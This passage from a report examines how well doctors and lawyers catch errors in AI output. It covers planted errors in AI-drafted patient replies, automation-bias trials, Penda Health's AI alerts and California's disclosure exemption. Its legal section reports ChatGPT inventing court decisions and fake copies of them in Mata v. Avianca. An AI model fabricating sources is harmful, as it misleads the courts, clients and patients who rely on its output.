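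Eight weeks after the appointments, doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and somewhere on its list in 90%. The older g-AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of the simulated cases. The two studies used different cases and scoring methods, but the gap is a reason not to assume that results with actors will carry over to a clinic.

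As with GSK's drug-safety model, physicians could not have used AMIE's confidence to identify the cases that most needed checking, because it was unrelated to whether the diagnosis was correct.

Independent physicians found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' own doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and consult the medical record. They were also supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed (27%), they reported that they had not had a chance to read either. Research staff had to email the documents, which took time. The Boston doctors still saw the patients themselves, whereas the physician in g-AMIE's workflow relies almost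 entirely on such documents.

Live supervision also takes a physician's attention for the whole chat. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at Alan, a telehealth company whose chatbot, Mo, answers patients directly. A general practitioner has to rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over the conversation. A patient could act on a bad reply before the practitioner reviews it, but would have at most 15 minutes to do so.

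Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the studies of g-AMIE and of AMIE's use in the clinic. The Boston study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improves on ordinary care, a limitation that Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*.

A larger trial may answer that question. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare Google's AI with standard practice in online consultations across the United States. Google has since launched the study, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. Google has also extended AMIE to video consultations, but the test described in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level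 audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) again used simulated consultations.

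## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Many American hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician edits each draft before sending it. This is the kind of review before delivery that Anthropic's policy requires for individual medical advice. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues, unlike the g-AMIE researchers, planted errors in the drafts. The physicians missed about two thirds of the errors.

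### From the patient's message to the reply

Patients can write to their clinic through a patient portal, which is a secure website or app. Someone having radiotherapy might ask whether a new rash is a side effect. At hospitals that use software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, the question arrives in an inbox called In-Basket. The software gives a language model the question, selected facts from the patient's record and instructions written by Epic, and the model's draft reply appears in the inbox. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes this workflow at the Mayo Clinic, where clinicians remain responsible for checking each draft.

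The clinician can send the draft unchanged, edit it, or ignore it and write their own reply. Clinicians ignore most drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 147,000 exchanges from three months at Stanford Health Care, each with a patient's message, an AI draft and the clinician's reply. In a sample of 1,570, clinicians had used the draft only 132 times (8%). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in other live pilots. But even at 8%, Stanford's clinicians would still have sent about 12,000 AI-assisted replies in three months, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use such tools.

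### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, and edited the drafts as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination.
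- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The child's case was among the worst, with 15 physicians failing to correct the error. For each error, between seven and nine physicians (35–45%) sent the draft unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

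PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts on average. They therefore caught about a third, the same rate assumed for the hypothetical reviewer of 10,000 drafts in the opening example.

Some physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in. If 13 to 15 missed each error and seven to nine of them made no changes, four to eight changed another part of the draft. A clinic that judged its doctors' attention by counting edits would have rated these reviews as careful.

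The misspelled drug name was visible on the screen, but a physician could notice the omission of ketoacidosis only by working out what the child's symptoms might mean. The number of physicians who missed each error nevertheless varied by no more than two. Software could have helped with the visible errors. A drug dictionary would flag the misspelling, and a grounding check against current vaccination guidance might flag the outdated advice.

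Medical Economics reports that 95% of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance and 80% said it reduced their mental workload. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) thought the drafts were safe to use. Since only one physician had corrected every error, at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a faulty reply. A hospital should therefore not treat its doctors' confidence as evidence that review is working.

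The study is small. The five catches out of 20 in the child's case are compatible with a true catch rate of about 9% to 49%. The study also tested only four errors, too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a draft, and a different four could have produced a noticeably different average.

The catch rate in a real clinic could be higher or lower. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts contained errors, and serious errors are probably rarer in practice. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have faded because most drafts were fine, in which case it could fade further when nearly all of them are. On the other hand, a real doctor may know the patient and faces the consequences of a mistake. Real doctors can also ignore the draft, as Stanford's clinicians usually did.

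The study had no comparison group either. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so some of them might have mistaken the child's condition for a stomach bug even without a draft. Randomised trials that give wrong suggestions to some doctors and not to others can show whether the suggestions cause such mistakes.

### How often drafts are wrong

The harm that reaches patients depends on how many drafts are dangerous and how often doctors catch them. An early estimate of how many are dangerous came in 2024 from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Its researchers had GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question, and then draft the replies. Six radiation oncologists judged 58.3% of the drafts fit to send without editing. They thought that 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and that 0.6% carried a risk of death,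 most often because the draft did not urgently tell the patient to seek care.

At those rates, 71 of every 1,000 drafts would be risky, including six that could be fatal. Reviewers who caught a third of the risky drafts would miss about 47, including four that could be fatal. This estimate combines an old model's errors in cancer care with a catch rate from primary care, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

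The oncologists also answered the same questions without AI. Their edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to their unaided answers. They may have kept the extra material because they thought it useful, but a doctor who starts from a draft may also never think of the answer they would have written without it.

Newer drafts need less editing but still contain errors. Cao and colleagues took 51 real messages that called for clinical judgement and compared Epic's drafts with those from two systems run by the Mayo Clinic, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians who did not know the source of each draft judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the Mayo systems' drafts.

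Yet all three systems recommended a blood test every six months to a patient with prostate cancer for whom that schedule was wrong. One of the Gemini drafts mentioned a medicine that was not in the patient's chart, and another wrongly told a patient to fast before a prostate test. Cao and colleagues did not count such errors systematically. The Mayo systems' lead over Epic was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. This is slightly worrying because a fuller and kinder reply may make a wrong recommendation easier to believe.

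In the Stanford data, clinicians seem to reject many bad drafts, particularly those with conspicuous faults such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. Chen and colleagues built an automatic checker that compares each draft with clinicians' past replies to similar messages. It flagged an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had ignored.

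Subtler errors, such as failing to send a patient for urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the drafts that clinicians used. This fits with the missed blood clot and ketoacidosis in the simulation. But the checker flagged only 36 errors in the used drafts, so one or two cases could explain the difference. It also read the drafts, not the final replies, and clinicians may have corrected some errors before sending.

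Such a checker could add another layer of review. On 100 messages that a physician had also labelled, it found 58% of the errors, and 44% of its labels were correct. If it screened drafts for a doctor who catches a third of errors, and the two missed errors independently, about 28% of errors would get through instead of 67%. That assumes the doctor fixes every error the checker correctly flags, which is optimistic when more than half of its labels are wrong. Many of the errors it looks for, such as a lack of empathy, are much less serious than a missed emergency.

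### Why careful review may not save time

Hospitals adopt these tools largely to save clinicians' time. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, measured the time saved with nine eye doctors in India, who answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third could only tell the model what to change.

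| Method | Average time per answer |
|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 seconds |
| Direct editing, all answers | 28 seconds |
| Direct editing, only answers the doctor changed | 50 seconds |
| Instructing the model, only answers the doctor changed | 85 seconds |

Nearly all of the time saved came from drafts that the doctors left unchanged. When editing directly, they changed 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%), and those took about as long as writing an answer. The other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each. A typical draft had around 60 words, which most people need 15 to 20 seconds to read, so the doctors had little time to consider whether it was right.

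The doctors knew they were letting some things pass. One draft allowed patients to wash their hair in the bath a week after surgery. A doctor who would normally advise waiting two weeks left this unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Another doctor worried that the drafts were changing how they thought.

Evidence from clinics suggests that AI drafts save a modest amount of time at best. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at New York University in which using a draft cut clinicians' response time by about 20 seconds, though reviewing and editing might cancel out the gain. The scoping review found that measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt less burdened.

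Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) goes further, reporting that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing replies. The researchers, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, estimated this without timing anyone, and no clinician was editing drafts for real patients. Their paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), uses 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, but 144,000 of them were for training models, and the drafts were tested on sets of 100 to 300.

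Seegmiller and colleagues compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. A judging model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Anything without a match would have to be added, and the rest of the draft would have to be deleted. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, covered 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of its draft was worth keeping. They estimate that the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25–26%.

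Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that editing 75% of a message might take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. He guessed that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30%. By the study's measure, even the best drafts leave about 75% of the editing to do. But Burdick also said that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages, so whether drafts help probably depends on the message.

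The comparison may also exaggerate how much editing drafts need. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced edits by only 24%, slightly less than the best AI drafts did. Two competent doctors can answer the same patient quite differently, and a busy doctor will often accept wording they would not have chosen.

Some of the differences went beyond wording. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. The models offered treatment plans in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of the clinicians' replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be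 pregnant. A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence in the draft is true might not think to ask about pregnancy.

All this gives a doctor with a full inbox a reason to review lightly. Approving a plausible draft takes about 20 seconds, while correcting it takes as long as writing a reply. Suppose a doctor spent an extra minute checking each draft against the patient's record. If 7.1% of drafts were risky and the extra check always worked, the doctor would spend about 14 extra minutes for each risky draft found. The extra minute is also more than twice the average saving of 24 seconds in the Indian study, so the tool would slow the doctor down. As models improve and risky drafts become rarer, finding each one will take longer. The doctor does this extra work every day, but it benefits only a few patients, who will probably never know about it.

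None of these studies tested whether the burden of editing makes doctors less careful. Professional pride and the fear of a malpractice claim give doctors reasons to be careful, and a doctor who dislikes a draft can always discard it. A flawed draft is therefore most likely to be sent when it looks good enough.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's Assembly Bill 3030 lets health care providers use AI-generated messages without telling patients about the AI if a clinician has reviewed them. The law covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*. It does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

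The AI notice comes with instructions for reaching a human. Patients see it at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat, and hear it at the start and end of a phone call. State regulators can act against facilities that break the rule, and the medical boards can act against physicians who do.

The exemption covers any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, listed this exemption among the bill's recent amendments. In August 2026, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still described the notice rule as existing law. The state added another law on AI in health care services at the end of September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026).

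AB 3030 does not define "reviewed", set a minimum review time or require the clinic to keep a record of the review. The reviewer does not have to be a doctor or know the relevant specialty. This could matter because the registered nurse in the Mayo Clinic study often commented that a reply should go to the treating physician before anyone sent it.

If Biro's physicians had been treating real patients in California, every faulty reply they sent would have qualified for the exemption, as long as they had read it. The parents of the child with ketoacidosis would have received a message about a stomach bug from their own doctor, with no sign that software had written it. In the earlier example, where 71 of 1,000 drafts were risky, review would stop about 24 of the risky ones, and the other 47 would reach patients without a notice.

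It is unclear how much a notice would help those 47 patients. Some might call the clinic to check, particularly if the notice included a phone number. If one in ten did, they would catch about five more errors. But the notice would also appear on 929 sound replies. Some patients might ignore good advice because of it, and others would soon stop noticing it.

The best argument for the exemption is that it rewards clinics for having someone read the messages. If AB 3030 required a notice on every AI-drafted message, even those a person had reviewed, a clinic could attach the notice, skip the review and still comply. All 71 risky replies would then go out, and a third of the patients who received them would have to spot the problem for the notice to work as well as a doctor with a low catch rate. The exemption also reduces paperwork for health workers, which lawyers writing for LexBlog describe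 as one of the aims the law balances, along with being open about AI and limiting harm.

There is also some evidence that reviewed drafts are better than what doctors write alone. In the Indian study, other doctors rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated unaided answers harmful 14 times and directly edited drafts seven times. The unaided answers averaged only about 90 characters, which probably counted against them. Still, putting a warning only on the assisted answers would have steered patients towards the worse ones.

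These arguments support giving clinics a reason to review, but they don't justify leaving patients unaware of the AI's part. A short line saying that AI drafted the message and a named clinician checked it would be accurate and take little space. Anthropic's policy already requires clinics that use Claude for individual medical advice to disclose the AI's part. The state could keep the incentive to review by requiring only this short line for reviewed messages and the full notice for the rest.

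A stricter version could make the exemption depend on how well a clinic's reviewers perform. The clinic could occasionally plant a faulty draft in its doctors' inboxes, as Biro and colleagues did, and use software to block it from reaching the patient if the doctor approved it. Over a year, the clinic would collect far more than the 80 or so observations in the simulation, and they would come from its own doctors under their normal workload. The planted drafts would take up some of the doctors' time, but knowing that any draft might be a test would give them a reason to read carefully.

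## Trials of doctors given wrong AI suggestions

Doctors make worse diagnoses when given wrong AI advice than when given correct advice, even if they have had training in AI and can ignore the advice. Two randomised trials in Pakistan had the comparison group that the experiment with AI-drafted replies lacked. The first measured how much wrong advice worsened diagnoses, and the second tested a warning light meant to reduce that effect. In Kenya, a network of clinics instead uses AI to check clinicians' work.

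### Planted errors in Pakistan

Qazi and colleagues, from Lahore University of Management Sciences and several hospitals, ran the first trial between June and August 2025 and report it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could use their normal reference sources and could choose whether to read advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

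Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could see ChatGPT's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. According to the trial's advance registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned marks for listing plausible diagnoses, giving the evidence for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. The markers did not know which group a physician belonged to.

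| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was twice the average gap, or about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. The gap was probably even larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

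On the same assumption, and if the cases with flawed advice were as difficult as the rest, physicians still chose the correct diagnosis in roughly 55% to 60% of them. This figure does not measure how often they caught the errors, because a physician who never opened the advice could choose the correct diagnosis without seeing an error.

The comparison group also had AI advice, all of it error-free. The trial therefore measures how much worse doctors do when bad advice replaces good advice, not the net effect of giving them AI. If physicians scored 85% with good advice, 57% with bad advice and 70% with none, 15 points of the 28-point gap would be the benefit of good advice and only 13 the harm from bad advice. With these invented figures, AI would raise the average score as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 54% of cases. If the unaided score were 57% instead, the bad advice would have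 done no harm.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI support greatly improved their chance of making the right decision, but incorrect support lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

The effect can be much larger than in Pakistan. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Wrong suggestions may have been easier to accept because the radiologists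 were choosing a category on a standard scale, where neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart.

Both experiments compare final answers, so the doctors may have made some of the same errors without the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only cases in which a person first had the right answer and then switched to the system's wrong one. To use this measure, researchers must record each person's answer before showing the advice.

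### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light. This time, the advice to both groups contained errors in three cases.

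According to the trial's entry on the registry site ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light's colour depends on the average of the confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 give the advice. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that level but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). That figure covers all six cases, so it does not show whether the gain came from the cases with flawed AI advice. If all of it did, physicians gained about 15 points on those cases, roughly half the loss estimated from the first trial. But the cues may also have helped on the cases with sound advice, for example by reassuring physicians who would otherwise have rejected it. A clinic would need separate results for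 the two kinds of case to judge whether the cues help reviewers catch more errors.

The trial also tested the accuracy statement and the light together, so it cannot show whether either would work alone. A fixed statement is much cheaper, because a clinic can display it without running three more models on every case.

### When the light is wrong

Averaging can hide a good warning. In the example below, ChatGPT's usual accuracy is assumed to be 85%.

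| Hypothetical ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 50% | 78% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

In the second row, one model may have found a serious error, but the physician sees the same colour as in the third row, where all three models are fairly confident. Using the lowest rating instead of the average would preserve the warning but produce more false alarms.

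Even three ratings of 100% can be wrong, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. The planted errors may also have been easier for the models to detect than natural ones. A person inserted them, so GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to rate them as correct. GPT-5.1 supplies one of the three ratings, and it is more likely to rate a wrong answer highly when it produced that answer itself. The light may therefore work less well in a clinic than in the trial.

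A green light on wrong advice could make a doctor less careful than having no light at all. Suppose doctors notice 35% of errors with no light, 60% with a warning light and 20% with a green light. The table shows what would happen to 100 pieces of wrong advice.

| Share of wrong advice that the light flags | Errors noticed (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| No light | 35 |
| 80% | 52 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 20% | 28 |

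With these figures, the light does more harm than good if it flags fewer than about 38% of the errors. GSK's uncertainty scores would be a very poor basis for such a light, because they tended to be lower for inaccurate narratives. False reds may also lead a doctor to abandon sound advice or learn to ignore the colour.

### Penda Health: the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks the clinicians' work during the visit.

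Whenever the officer finishes a part of the patient's electronic record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, its reasons and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or keep it.

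With this order, the AI is less likely to mislead the officer, who has already written a plan. If the model misses a problem, the officer still has that plan. However, the officer has to do the whole consultation, so the arrangement does not suit a business that wants AI to write the first draft for its professionals.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited the tool with helping her detect a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

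Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The first month was an introductory period, and in March Penda began coaching clinicians to respond to the alerts.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after coaching began |
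|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

Error rates remained high. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. These rates depend on the raters' standards, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

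### Ignored alerts

At first, the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the AI's last rating of at least one part of the record was red. It also ran the tool for the comparison group without showing clinicians the alerts. In the first weeks, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red.

Some clinicians may never have noticed the alerts, which were slow to arrive and not always visible. Others wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, had respected colleagues coach them, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

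One patient who died during the study was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The case occurred early in the rollout, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

Coaching clinicians to clear red alerts teaches them to follow the tool rather than judge when it is wrong. The colours were only a rough guide to treatment errors, which physicians found in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and even 34% of those that ended in green. The colours had almost no relation to errors in the choice of tests, which physicians found in 29% of red visits and 31% of green ones.

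Responding to the alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

### The later randomised trial at Penda

Better records do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult reduced treatment failure within 14 days. Failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. From April to July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool.

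Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but chance could explain this difference. The plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

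The tool did improve the records. Six Kenyan family physicians oversaw the review of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better-rated treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, unlike in the earlier study.

Two features of the trial may have reduced the measured benefit. It added no incentives for following the alerts, although the earlier study found larger gains after Penda began coaching. It also began in the same network four days after that study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Among clinicians who used the tool in the earlier study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

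The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The physicians thought the officer's choice was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since officers ignored 232 alerts, they had followed at least part of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified cases. In many of those cases, the officer had probably followed only part of a sound recommendation.

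Physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice too often, while officers in Kenya often ignored advice that was good. According to Medical Economics, people distrust and override algorithmic advice in about 75% of studies on the subject, even after learning that it is more accurate, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A campaign against automation bias could therefore backfire if it simply made clinicians more suspicious of all AI suggestions.

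### What has followed the 2024 studies

In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues had fifty American physicians diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields, published the same year, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

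Later trials have found clearer benefits for doctors. In one reported by NEJM Clinician, 92 physicians made decisions about testing and treatment in five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better. They also took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). The same paper cites a review by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with LLMs outperformed unaided clinicians on several diagnostic measures, although many of the studies it reviewed had a high risk of bias.

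*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases from the trial by Goh and colleagues. It gave doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and scored 85%. The other group scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from either group's score with AI.

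The 2024 finding that AI barely helps doctors is therefore out of date, but doctors with AI still rarely outperform AI alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that also found this. A reviewer may still prevent some serious errors without improving the average if other edits make good answers worse, as some edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses did.

### Evidence for the remedies

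Training alone is not enough. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of it and still did much worse with flawed advice. All of them were trained, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without the course. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests in its summary of recent work that training may make AI more useful overall. Clinical experience offers some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists got most mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

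Warnings about particular cases have better support, though mainly from one trial of 72 physicians. The warnings need to be accurate as well as visible, and explanations from the AI are a poor substitute for them. *AI Consilium* describes research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

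Evidence is mixed on whether it helps doctors to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did at least as well overall as those who formed their own view first, and scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also spent about a minute less on each case.

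These findings can both be true. The AI in that trial was usually right, so deferring to it usually helped. If it had been wrong in half of the cases, as in Pakistan, the physicians who formed their own view first might have done better. A trial could test this by planting errors and varying whether physicians saw the AI's answer before or after forming their own view. Until then, forming a view first makes most sense for questions on which the AI often errs, or where one wrong answer could do serious harm.

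The doctor's view can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and compared the AI's supposedly independent diagnoses with the doctor's first three. All three appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI's input included the doctor's answers, which probably influenced it. A developer can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and then showing the doctor both answers.

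An AI second reader can correct more mistakes than it introduces. Physicians in that trial gave their own answers before seeing the AI's opinion, which then raised their scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12 (about 8% of all cases). At Penda, a similar check improved treatment plans but has not yet been shown to improve patients' health.

None of these trials tested a second doctor. Evidence from nurses' double checks suggests that a second checker may rely on the first one's approval. A clinic could hide both the first doctor's verdict and the AI's from the second doctor, but it would have to pay for two full assessments of each case.

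## Lawyers checking AI-written court filings

Courts required a named person to answer for every filing long before generative AI existed, and they can fine or suspend a lawyer who cites invented law. Even so, by late November 2026 a public database listed 2,334 cases involving material that AI had made up. Many of the lawyers in these cases had never opened the decisions they cited. The database cannot show what share of AI errors lawyers catch, because it includes only errors that reached a court and that somebody noticed.

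### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports its legal arguments or there is a serious case for changing the law. People who represent themselves certify the same when they sign. State courts have similar rules. In September 2025, a Texas judge found that at least six cases in a lawyer's motion did not support the points he had cited them for. The lawyer blamed AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025), the judge told him, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature."

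The American Bar Association, the largest American lawyers' organisation, applied the profession's existing duties to generative AI (GAI) in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand a tool's limits and verify its output. The duty of supervision requires managers to set clear policies on AI and make sure staff follow them. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. It sets no fixed amount of checking, because the amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

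Anthropic's policy is similarly vague about what counts as meaningful review. But unlike an AI-drafted message to a patient, a court filing also goes to an opponent with a strong reason to look for mistakes and a judge who may look up the cases.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known early case, a passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury. The passenger's lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the brief without reading any of the decisions it cited. When Avianca's lawyers and the court could not find the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had invented those too.

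In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the judge punished them for refusing to correct the record as well as for the original error.

### The count since then

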